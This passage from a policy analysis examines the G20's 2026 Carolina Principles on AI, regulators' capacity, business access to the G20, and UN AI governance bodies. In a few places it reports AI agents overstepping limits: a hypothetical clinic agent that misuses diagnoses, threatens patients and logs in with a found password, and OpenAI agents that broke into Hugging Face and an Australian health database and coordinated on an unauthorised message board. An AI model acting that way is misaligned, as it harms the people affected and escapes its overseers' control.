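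Before the G20's 2023 summit, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation that advises governments, asked leaders to set "red lines" against uses such as mass surveillance and social scoring, according to its *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*. It also asked for laws on algorithmic transparency, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and action to implement the G20's 2019 AI Principles.

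By that standard, the ministers offered very little in Chapel Hill. They only "acknowledge" the 2019 principles, and they set no red lines. They say the Carolina Principles "respect and uphold members' commitments to fundamental freedoms", which adds nothing to each government's existing commitments. However, a text about emerging technologies in general was unlikely to list banned AI uses, and the EU supported it while banning social scoring at home.

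Months earlier, trade unions had objected to the American agenda for the G20. Veronica Nilsson, head of TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, said governments should be tackling technological disruption and accused them of fuelling it with "deregulation, fossil fuel expansion and unchecked corporate power", as quoted in TUAC's *G20 trade unions call for defence of democracy, rights and shared prosperity*. The ministers later devoted a pillar of their Statement to workers, but it is almost entirely about skills. They support apprenticeships, retraining and AI education, but do not mention wages, dismissals or collective bargaining.

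### Whether existing regulators could cope

One objection to the Principles is that existing regulators may not be able to fill the role III.1 gives them. The G20 ministers assume that these regulators have the necessary expertise and enforcement tools, and include no clause on their staff or budgets. The Ministerial Statement does mention "implementation capacity" and "skilled and informed public sector workforces", but as conditions for using AI in public services rather than for regulating it.

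The difficulty is greatest with general-purpose agents, because one agent can cause harm in several regulators' fields. Suppose 2,000 medical clinics use the same agent for office work and tell it to reduce unpaid bills. It reads patients' diagnoses to guess who will struggle to pay, then offers some of them instalment plans with interest and tells others that their treatment will stop. It also finds a password in an old email and uses it to log in to an insurer's system. A privacy regulator would handle the misuse of the diagnoses, a financial supervisor the instalment plans, a health regulator the threats to stop treatment, and the police the login.

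Suppose 120 people complain about a product, 30 to each of the four authorities, and each authority investigates only once it has received 50 complaints. None of them would investigate, although a single body receiving all the complaints would have started after the 50th.

Even if the authorities shared their findings, they might lack the legal power to deal with the cause. The agent assumes it may use any access it has, and only the developer can correct that. But the health regulator supervises clinics, and the privacy regulator may have no authority over a developer that never held the patients' records. They could penalise the clinics one by one until enough of them stopped using the agent, but that would be slow and would not help the law firms and schools that use the same agent.

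The authorities would also need people who can read the agent's logs and reproduce its behaviour. If each hired its own team of five, the government would need 20 specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire. A shared team might need only five.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder still to assign to a regulator. OpenAI's agents were in testing, so no clinic, bank or other customer was using them, and no sector regulator clearly had jurisdiction. The police can investigate an intrusion, but computer-crime laws usually require that somebody intended it.

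Supporters of the Principles can answer much of this. A new AI agency would have to recruit the same scarce specialists, and it would start with no knowledge of clinics or consumer credit. It would still need the health regulator to judge whether the threats had endangered any patient. The clinics also remain responsible under existing law for what they send to patients, whatever software they use.

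The ministers also left room to fix these problems. Under III.2, a government could write a new rule that applies to the developer. In III.1, the ministers want regulators to use lessons learned "across technology applications", and a shared complaints database or technical team would be a good way to do that. Regulators could also gain expertise by running the sandboxes in Part II, although supervising them also requires staff.

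A government will write a new rule under III.2, or update an old one under III.5, only if someone notices that current law is failing. A regulator without the staff to read the agent's logs will not produce the evidence, and existing law will seem to be working because nobody has found a gap. A government that wants to follow III.1 should therefore fund its regulators first, and the ministers could have recommended this in a sentence. This matters more in some countries than in others, since some regulators are far better staffed.

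### Who had access to the G20

Another objection is that business had much better access to the G20 than anyone else. Altman, Huang and Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, each held a "fireside chat" with Lutnick at the meeting. Musk, Zuckerberg and Hassabis addressed the ministers by video. The main press accounts mention no speaker from a union, a consumer group or an independent safety organisation.

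Such groups normally reach the G20 through its "engagement groups", networks outside government that send recommendations to ministers and leaders. They include the C20 for civil society, which CIVICUS's *Diplomacy in troubled times* describes as an official forum since 2013, the L20 for trade unions, the T20 for think tanks and the B20 for business. South Africa's presidency in 2025 had 13 of them, according to Miolene (2025), in *What does the United States' G20 presidency mean for the world?*

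The United States acknowledged only the B20, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026). The union federation IndustriALL (2026) also reported that the American presidency had not recognised the L20.

Even the B20 lost some standing, though to other business leaders. The White House chose the Business Roundtable, an association of leading American companies' chief executives, to lead corporate engagement. Officials called the older structure "cumbersome", according to Fox Business' *Business Roundtable to lead corporate engagement at G20*. The Roundtable plans to bring more than 120 members to Trump National Doral, the president's golf resort, on 12 December, two days before the leaders' summit. At least one chief executive from each G20 economy is due to join them. The B20 still held its own summit in Washington in November, according to the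 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *B20 USA 2026*.

The ministers' documents have a similar slant. The ministers name only industry and academia as partners in I.5, on research priorities, and they promise to "actively engage the private sector" in the Statement's sixth pillar. They never name civil society or trade unions, even in the pillar on workers. "Other relevant stakeholders" appear once in the Principles, as partners in education and training.

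This could affect how governments apply III.6, on the cost of delayed adoption. Companies can put a figure on what a delay costs them. Patients, employees and people who live next to data centres know more about the harm caused by adopting a technology badly. A government that hears mostly from companies will have good figures for the cost of delay but not for that harm.

The American defence is that the G20 had grown too big to be useful. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mocked South Africa's version as a "G100" and said the United States had "whittled down the G20 back to basics", Miolene reported. Some independent analysts partly agree. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump's 2026 G20 Agenda* cites an argument that senior officials "waste weeks" negotiating policies when they could be having real conversations. It also cites a review that found members' commitment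 fell as the agenda grew. The Stimson Center's *G20 2026* (2025) suggested that the American presidency could bring a "necessary rightsizing". The Stimson Center helps lead the T20, one of the groups the United States left out, so it had no obvious interest in making that argument.

A smaller G20 may well work better, and the ministers in Chapel Hill did reach a consensus. That is a reason to have fewer groups, but it doesn't justify keeping only business, and a resort gathering of more than 120 chief executives isn't small.

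Formal access had arguably achieved little. In 2024, under Brazil's presidency, the C20, L20, T20 and W20 (the women's group) issued a joint statement on AI, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. The engagement groups' *Sao Luis Declaration* (2024) recognised a role for civil society throughout "the whole life cycle of AI". Two years later, the ministers did not mention civil society. CAIDP asked the G20 for red lines before the 2021 summit and was still asking in 2023, when the engagement groups had full official status.

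The executives' speeches don't seem to have had much effect in Chapel Hill either. Kratsios said that a working group had already finalised the Principles, and the ministers did not adopt Huang's rule about actual harm. Companies would have had more influence while officials were still drafting, but it is unclear whom the working group consulted.

The groups that lost their official place have carried on without it. The T20 set up a workstream on AI and other technologies and planned a summit in New York for November, although no American official was assigned to receive its recommendations (T20 U.S., 2026). Wadsworth reports in *G20 Engagement Groups and Cross-Sector Allyship* that Mark Mittelhauser of the L20 said at an event that the unions had turned to public campaigns, coalitions and sympathetic governments. Richard Ponzio, who co-leads the T20, said at the same event that pressure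 from other members had already made the United States add a working group on trade. Lobbying a friendly government, which can hold up a draft it dislikes, may therefore be more useful to these groups than official status.

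## What the endorsement signals for the G20

Bloomberg's story in The Star described the endorsement as a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. Its meaning for the G20 is less clear, because the forum had been agreeing on AI texts since 2019. Some of the wording that sounded American in Chapel Hill had first appeared in 2023, and a promise on international governance that seemed to disappear there had already been dropped in 2025.

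### From Osaka to Johannesburg

The G20's first AI text went from ministers to leaders, the same route US officials planned for the Carolina Principles. Ministers agreed the G20 AI Principles in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019, and leaders endorsed them in Osaka three weeks later. They come from a recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The principles describe qualities that good AI should have, which a government can pursue with a great deal of law or very little.

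In *AI and the G20*, Stal saw no major change at the next three summits. Stal also writes that India and South Africa boycotted the Osaka Track, a related framework, partly because they feared for their digital sovereignty. Some developing countries in the G20 were therefore worried about sovereignty years before ministers wrote it into the Carolina Principles.

Leaders went further in New Delhi in 2023. They promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", as quoted in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024). They listed matters that governments had to address, including human rights, human oversight and regulation. But they also committed to a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach", so that phrase was in G20 texts three years before Chapel Hill.

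The G20 leaders repeated both promises in Rio de Janeiro in 2024. Their digital ministers had met in Maceió two months earlier and discussed AI mainly as a way to promote inclusive development and reduce inequality, according to the G20's declaration (2024).

In Johannesburg in November 2025, the G20 leaders dropped the phrase "on international governance for AI". In the AI section of their declaration, they promised "further discussions" to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and mitigate its risks, but did not say what kind of governance the discussions might lead to. They also dropped the pro-innovation phrase but kept the list of concerns, including human rights and human oversight.

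The United States did not attend the Johannesburg summit, as IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth* (2025) records, so American negotiators are unlikely to have struck out the governance promise there. South Africa was still interested in the subject. Its G20 *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025) had met in September, and the chair's statement from that meeting stressed "global AI governance" in which developing countries could take part. But a chair's statement is the host's own summary, and members do not have to agree to every word. Some government may have objected to the idea once leaders had to endorse it.

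### What changed in Chapel Hill

The first three texts below came from leaders and the Chapel Hill documents from ministers, so Miami could still change the last column.

| | New Delhi, 2023 | Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Johannesburg, 2025 | Chapel Hill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 AI Principles | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed | Acknowledged |
| International discussions | "on international governance for AI" | "on international governance for AI" | "further discussions" | "allowing for engagement in international discussions" |
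| Pro-innovation regulation | Yes | Yes | Not in the AI section | Yes, in detail |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Fundamental freedoms" |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The ministers kept the 2019 principles but "acknowledged" them instead of "reaffirming" them, a weaker verb that recognizes the principles exist without renewing the commitment to them. The weaker wording may not last. The South African chair also "acknowledged" the principles in September 2025, and leaders went back to "reaffirm" two months later.

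The 2019 principles are the only earlier AI text that the G20 ministers named in their Statement, probably because leaders agreed to them during Donald Trump's first term. The New Delhi and Rio declarations date from Joe Biden's presidency, and the Trump administration boycotted the Johannesburg summit.

The ministers' omission of the word "safe" is a strong sign of their priorities. Leaders in Rio and Johannesburg wanted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the ministers in Chapel Hill wanted it "secure and trustworthy". Security means resisting intruders, while safety also means that a system doesn't cause harm of its own accord, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The word "safety" occurs once in the three Chapel Hill documents, in a list of data that AI could help trading partners compare. The ministers also left out explainability, bias and ethics, although they kept privacy,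 data protection and accountability.

The G20 ministers replaced the old list of concerns with advice on existing sector rules, sandboxes and the downsides of delay. G20 leaders had earlier named regulation as one of the things needed to make AI safe, whereas the ministers wanted new rules to focus on gaps in existing ones.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Carolina Principles cover every emerging technology, and science and trade ministers have less reason than heads of government to write about human rights. But the ministers also left the same concerns out of the Ministerial Statement and the AI Prosperity Objectives, which are largely about AI.

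### What a perfect compliance score measures

If G20 promises on AI have little effect, it matters less which ones the ministers dropped. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which checks whether members keep selected summit promises, scored members' compliance with the New Delhi promise on AI governance at 95 per cent in its interim report and 100 per cent in its final one.

*2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) split the promise into two parts, promoting international cooperation on AI and furthering discussions on its international governance. It scored 19 countries and the European Union, giving +1 for doing both, 0 for cooperation alone and −1 for neither. Eighteen members received +1, while Argentina and Mexico received 0. The average was 0.90, which the scorers convert to 95% by adding one and dividing by two.

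On this scale, 50 per cent can mean that every member did only the easier part, or that half the members did everything and the other half did nothing. The total is zero only if no member does anything.

It was also very hard to score badly. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by consensus, and the scorers counted Argentina's agreement to it as "strong action" on cooperation. By that standard, all 19 countries had earned at least a 0 from that resolution, which none of them opposed, so the total could hardly have fallen below 50 per cent. Under the guidelines, "verbal reference affirmation" also counts as action, and a member can "promote" cooperation by continuing something it was already doing.

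Argentina's score had risen to +1 by the final report. Two of the steps that Raina and Batra added were joining a group of countries that supports a voluntary code for AI developers and helping to adopt an international convention on AI. Both took place in May 2024, before the interim period closed on 19 May, so some of the improvement probably came from more thorough research rather than from later action by Argentina.

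This is at most a minor criticism of the scorers, who measured what leaders had promised. Leaders promised to promote discussion, and discussion took place. The scores can't show whether it would have happened anyway, or whether it made any AI system safer. It quite likely would have happened anyway, given how much attention AI was getting in those months.

The American score best illustrates how a government can keep a promise to discuss something and then turn against it. The United States received +1 for the period up to October 2024. Less than two years later, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

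The Carolina Principles would probably score just as highly, since governments with or without an AI law can claim to follow them. It would be better evidence of an effect if a minister narrowed or withdrew a bill and gave the Principles as the reason, especially if the bill had been likely to pass.

### The American agenda

The Carolina Principles also came from an unusual presidency. In *Finale in Miami*, published on 4 December by the German research institute SWP, Brozus (2026) called the presidency "disruptive" in the title and used the subtitle "priorities and provocations".

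The United States cut the G20's agenda, but AI became a much larger part of what was left. In Rio, leaders had issued 85 paragraphs, three of them about AI, on subjects from hunger to the oceans. The cover of Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a magazine of articles by G20 leaders, lists only economic growth, affordable energy and "innovation through technology" as priorities, and describes the last as "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone".

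The smaller agenda also changed which topics AI was grouped with. In Rio, leaders placed their paragraphs on AI in a chapter on reforming global governance institutions, alongside the UN, the development banks and the trading system. In Johannesburg they put AI under a heading about sustainable development, and the Americans put it under innovation. Officials working under the innovation heading had little reason to ask who should govern AI internationally.

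South Africa's exclusion removed the government with the most reason to defend the 2025 text. The G20 usually keeps the previous host involved through a "troika" of past, present and future presidencies. South Africa had run the AI task force and helped the African Union develop an AI for Africa Initiative to improve African countries' access to computing power, data and training. Leaders welcomed the initiative in Johannesburg, but the ministers who met in Chapel Hill did not mention it.

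But the American presidency does not fully explain the endorsement. In the same week, and in the same state, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors backed investment in AI while calling for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*. Both meetings had the same host, so the difference is probably due partly to the finance officials themselves, who are used to thinking about how a whole system can fail.

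### The Miami summit and the Manchester Compact

G20 leaders will consider the Carolina Principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They will also have rival ideas from Britain, which takes over the presidency at the summit. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the leaders meet.

In September, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI. Trump had spoken against such attempts hours earlier.

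He was more specific on 30 November, when he appeared before a committee of senior members of Parliament. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city where IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) places the 2027 summit. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, set out four guardrails:

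- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham gave the committee his reasons for urgency, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He said the AI Security Institute had just written to him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it called this highly uncertain. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's cyber security centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Ministers did not have this information in Chapel Hill.

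The four guardrails are compatible with the Carolina Principles. Few existing regulators require AI developers to report incidents or give independent experts access, so a government could present both duties as filling a gap under III.2. G20 members could also agree a Manchester Compact without withdrawing the Carolina Principles. Ministers left the 2019 principles in place when they supported the Carolina Principles, and leaders could add a third text in the same way.

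Getting American consent will be harder. Trump will still be president throughout the British year, and *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that he rejects the global rules Burnham wants. Burnham seems to be trying to win him over. He told the committee that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from Trump, and on his September trip to the UN he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States.

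If that fails, Britain could follow the precedent of Johannesburg, where leaders adopted the 2025 declaration without the United States and despite Argentina's opposition, according to allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025). G20 consensus evidently doesn't require every member to agree, so Britain could push the Compact through on similar terms or offer it only to willing members. But most of the developers it is aimed at are American, and without US government support it would depend on the companies' goodwill or on other countries' laws.

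Britain might pass one such law, but Burnham's government has decided to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the meantime, Britain will largely rely on existing law, much as the Carolina Principles recommend, while it asks for something stronger abroad. If the talks on the Compact drag on, the domestic law may be late too. G20 diplomacy would then have delayed regulation even though no one had agreed to avoid it.

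### A lasting norm, one host's text or a minimum

The endorsement could mark a lasting change in what G20 governments regard as normal AI policy. The best evidence is that the change began before the United States took over the G20 presidency. Leaders had favoured pro-innovation regulation since 2023, and the United States did not attend the summit at which they stopped promising to discuss international governance. China and the European Union, which have little need to please the United States on AI rules, also supported the endorsement.

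The 2025 declaration partly supports this view, but it also counts against it, because leaders dropped the pro-innovation phrase and kept human oversight. If the norm had been steadily taking hold, leaders would probably have kept that phrase the year before the endorsement. It is also early to call any change lasting. The 2019 principles became a standing part of G20 language because leaders kept naming them under successive presidencies, and no G20 leaders' declaration has yet named the Carolina Principles.

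Alternatively, the endorsement may mostly reflect which country held the presidency. When writing about AI, Brazil focused on inequality, South Africa on African development, and the United States on growth, while Britain proposes to focus on human control. Other forums follow the same pattern. Ministers of the G7 (2026), whose members include the United States, made commitments on AI safety in Paris in May, when France was the host. Three months later, American officials hosted a meeting whose documents hardly used the word "safety".

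The British presidency is a weaker corrective than it looks, because a host can choose the subject and write the first draft but cannot make the other members agree. Britain can easily put safety back on the agenda, but it can restore the New Delhi promise for all members only if the Trump administration accepts words that it left out when it hosted.

The remaining possibility is that the Principles are the least that everyone could accept. Kratsios told reporters that governments could apply them "within any legal system", according to IANS. If the Principles fit the legal systems of China, the European Union and the United States, they can't require much change in any of them. China's acceptance of the Principles also supports this view, because it rejected parts of the finance ministers' statement in the same week.

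A true minimum, though, should contain everything the members already agreed on, and nearly all of them had accepted human rights and human oversight as concerns in Johannesburg ten months earlier. Both are missing now because the minimum depends on which members attend, and the Chapel Hill meeting included the United States but not South Africa. The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. The ministers' obligations are a minimum, while their emphasis on growth and the drawbacks of delay comes from the host. The case for a lasting change of norms is the weakest of the three for now, though the loss of the promise on international governance is real evidence for it.

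The Miami declaration would help to distinguish between these accounts. If leaders adopt the Carolina Principles by name and repeat the ministers' wording on sovereignty, the case for a lasting change gets somewhat stronger. If they merely take note of the Principles, or reaffirm the 2019 ones in the same paragraph, they will be giving the new principles at most equal standing with the old. Any sentence on keeping humans in control of AI would be more surprising, since it would mean that the Trump administration had accepted part of Burnham's argument while chairing the G20. Leaders might also fail to agree on a declaration, which would leave the Principles as a ministers' text and would be evidence about the state of the G20 more than about AI.

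The first British agenda should be more informative, because Britain will have to decide what to do with a text it did not write. It could assign a working group to carry out the Carolina Principles, or leave them out and build everything around the Compact. The Compact's form matters too. A version that needs every member's consent will probably be as vague as the New Delhi promise, while one for willing members could specify who reports an incident, to whom and how fast. South Korea is due to host in 2028. If leaders still cite the Carolina Principles then, after two presidencies with no stake in them, the principles will be much harder to dismiss as an American project.

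## What the endorsement signals for AI governance at the United Nations

In August 2025, three months before G20 leaders stopped promising to discuss "international governance for AI", the UN General Assembly created two bodies for that discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy. The US government opposes both. In Chapel Hill it secured agreement on a sentence about national sovereignty, which it could cite against either body or any stronger one that develops from them.

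### What the two bodies may do

UN members adopted both mandates without a vote, in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add shorter briefs on single topics. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can write that a safeguard often fails but can't order anyone to replace it. The Assembly gave them no power to inspect a company or demand access to its models.

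The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Its mandate covers subjects that the G20 ministers left out, including human rights and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. But governments attend only to hold discussions and share experience, and the two co-chairs then write a non-binding summary. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first meeting. If they had been the only speakers and had shared two eight-hour days equally, each would have had just under six minutes. Neither body may deal with military AI.

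Two later decisions could change this. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which members first promised to create the two bodies. It may decide during that review whether to keep them.

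### What they had produced by December 2026

The Panel presented its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in Geneva on 6 July. According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary, the experts found that AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology, and concluded that keeping AI safe requires stronger independent evaluation and common standards. That conclusion comes close to a recommendation, although the report is "non-prescriptive". In a statement on the UN's page for the report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew from it that "the cost of waiting is rising". The G20 ministers, by contrast, were worried in III.6 about waiting to adopt AI.

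The Panel's briefs are more specific. The September brief described how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Few regulators could investigate such an incident alone, so governments could use the Panel's work as "operational evidence" when they review rules under III.5, at least for deployed technologies. A second brief, in November, recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, where models can be less safe.

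The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 60 ministers took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres said later that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before. This wider attendance may be the meeting's most important result.

The co-chairs' conclusions were mild. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise has to be weighed against its risks; countries have very unequal access to computing power and skills; governments must protect human rights, especially children's; and nobody can govern AI alone. On the last point, they wrote that the UN "offers a distinctive convening platform". None of the four deals with how to test or control the most capable models.

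### The American objection

Kratsios set out the American position at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", as quoted in the NBC News story *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The UN's summary of the meeting has "centralized control *in* global governance", which would leave room for global governance that is less centralized. Kratsios settled the question five months later when he told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to the White House's text of the speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

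Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also said that the UN's Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", although its first full meeting was still five months away. In the same speech he recommended "sector-specific regulation", which became III.1 of the Carolina Principles. He treated sector rules at home and the absence of governance above the national level as parts of one policy. The G20 ministers supported sector rules but wrote nothing that amounts to rejecting governance above the national level.

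His argument for local rules works when the harm is local, because a hospital's regulator knows the hospital's patients better than a committee in Geneva would, but it works badly when the cause and the harm are in different countries. On 23 September 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia can punish the intrusion, but it has little say over how an American company contains its agents.

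The US government has also objected to the UN bodies as they are. In February 2026 it forced a vote on appointing the Panel's members, although it had let the resolution that created the Panel pass without one. According to the UN's record, the American delegate spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Britain, Canada, China, Mexico, South Korea and the European Union all welcomed the Panel or supported its work.

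American officials are less hostile to cooperation that creates no institution. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He said the administration had not decided how far to go. The Center on International Cooperation noted that by October the administration had a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

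### The calls for something stronger

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a "global compact on AI" at the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025. Bhaumik reports in *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* that Modi wanted governments to base it on human oversight, safety-by-design, transparency, and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. By Lutnick's count, India supported the Carolina Principles nine months later, which mention neither human oversight nor safety-by-design.

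India does not want the UN bodies to expand on their own initiative. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, its UN ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), welcomed the Panel but asked that its work stay "firmly anchored" in the mandate governments had agreed on. India seems to want governments to write the rules together, rather than have rules develop from expert reports.

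At the Security Council in 2025, several smaller countries had asked for more than light-touch rules. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone's wanted one that would limit the power of "a few countries and private companies".

Guterres made the most detailed proposal on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. He asked governments to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard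 to push for it.

The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation and medicine because governments "acted to hold their makers to account", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The G20 ministers also want governments to learn from mature technologies, but the main lesson they drew was that rules should be adaptable and predictable.

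### What the ministers wrote about international institutions

None of the three Chapel Hill documents mentions the United Nations or any other international organisation except the G20 itself. They omit even the OECD, whose work the G20 used for its 2019 AI Principles. The UN's omission may still have been a snub, given the host's views.

South Africa's G20 task force had been much warmer towards the UN a year earlier. In the G20 chair's statement of 30 September 2025, the task force recalled the Global Digital Compact, welcomed two General Assembly resolutions on AI, and thanked five UN agencies and offices. But it did not name the Panel or the Dialogue, which the Assembly had created five weeks before.

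The task force also affirmed that governments are "entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI", so concern for sovereignty was not an American addition. But it tied that right to "international law", a condition the ministers in Chapel Hill left out of their own sentence on sovereignty.

The wording the ministers kept is compatible with both UN bodies. Their sentence allows for "engagement in international discussions", which covers the Dialogue. In III.9, they promote voluntary cooperation and sharing best practice, which is close to the UN General Assembly's description of the Dialogue's purpose. In III.4, they favour international standards, some of which come from a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union. A government could attend the Dialogue, read the Panel's reports and change its laws in response without departing from any of the 24 aims.

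Guterres's framework would be harder to reconcile with the ministers' wording. Governments could take part voluntarily, but independent oversight of AI models by an international body goes further than discussion. The wording doesn't settle whether the two conflict. An opponent could argue that the ministers asked members to "develop their own policies" and that this framework would do it for them. A supporter could answer that a country uses its sovereignty when it chooses to join an international agreement.

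### Whether anyone has used the principles at the UN

Stan expected agreed G20 language to influence what national regulators "believe they have licence to do". It could also influence the UN, where a delegate who opposes a new AI body could quote the sovereignty sentence to the other governments that supported that sentence. They would find it awkward to disagree.

Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate, and that President Trump said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Security Council the next day, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning is very close to the Chapel Hill sentence, in which ministers allow for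 discussions and preserve sovereignty.

But the available accounts of these meetings do not report anyone citing the Carolina Principles. Accounts of Guterres's November speeches and his September press conference, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) covered two weeks after the endorsement, do not mention them either. No member of the Panel seems to have cited them. Reporters leave out most of what diplomats say, so someone may have mentioned the Principles in passing, but if they had become an important argument at the UN, some sign of it would probably have appeared by now.

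A vote in late November was a better test, because governments had to give reasons. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence the review of UN digital policy before talks had started, and Canada's objections were mainly procedural. Nobody is reported to have mentioned the Principles, although several of the opponents had supported them in September.

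Other supporters of the Principles backed the draft resolution, which Russia wrote and Mexico voted for. Russia's deputy UN ambassador said the full Assembly would consider it in December, according to *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If the Principles had committed G20 members against a larger UN role, Russia could hardly have proposed one twelve weeks later. The European Union's vote does not indicate such a commitment either, since the EU had welcomed the Panel in February and was defending a separate UN process.

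So far, there is little evidence that the endorsement has weakened the UN's work. The American government was already invoking sovereignty at the UN months before Chapel Hill, and other governments had their own reasons for opposing the Russian draft.

### Whether advisory bodies have anything to lose

One reason to expect little effect is that the UN bodies don't regulate, so a G20 preference for existing sector rules takes no powers away from them. UN News (2026) describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and the resolution supports that description. The voting rules also protect both bodies. A single determined government can hold up a G20 text, but the General Assembly decides by majority vote, and the United States lost there by 115 votes.

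A shortage of money is a more immediate threat than the Principles. The Assembly told the UN to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, including for the travel of delegates from developing countries. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. A rich government can weaken the Dialogue just by not contributing, and the countries that joined their first discussion on AI this July would probably be the first to drop out.

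The argument that advisory bodies have nothing to lose also applies only to the bodies as they are now. Guterres wants governments to use them to build common baselines and independent oversight for frontier AI, and the Principles would matter more in negotiations over those measures. The General Assembly could approve such a framework over American objections, but it couldn't make American developers cooperate.

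French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested a way around this. In a video message to the Barbados summit, he argued that market access should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. American negotiators could respond by citing the Ministerial Statement's clause on "unnecessary market access barriers", which would help them more than the sovereignty sentence. The two sides would then be arguing about whether a safety condition is necessary.

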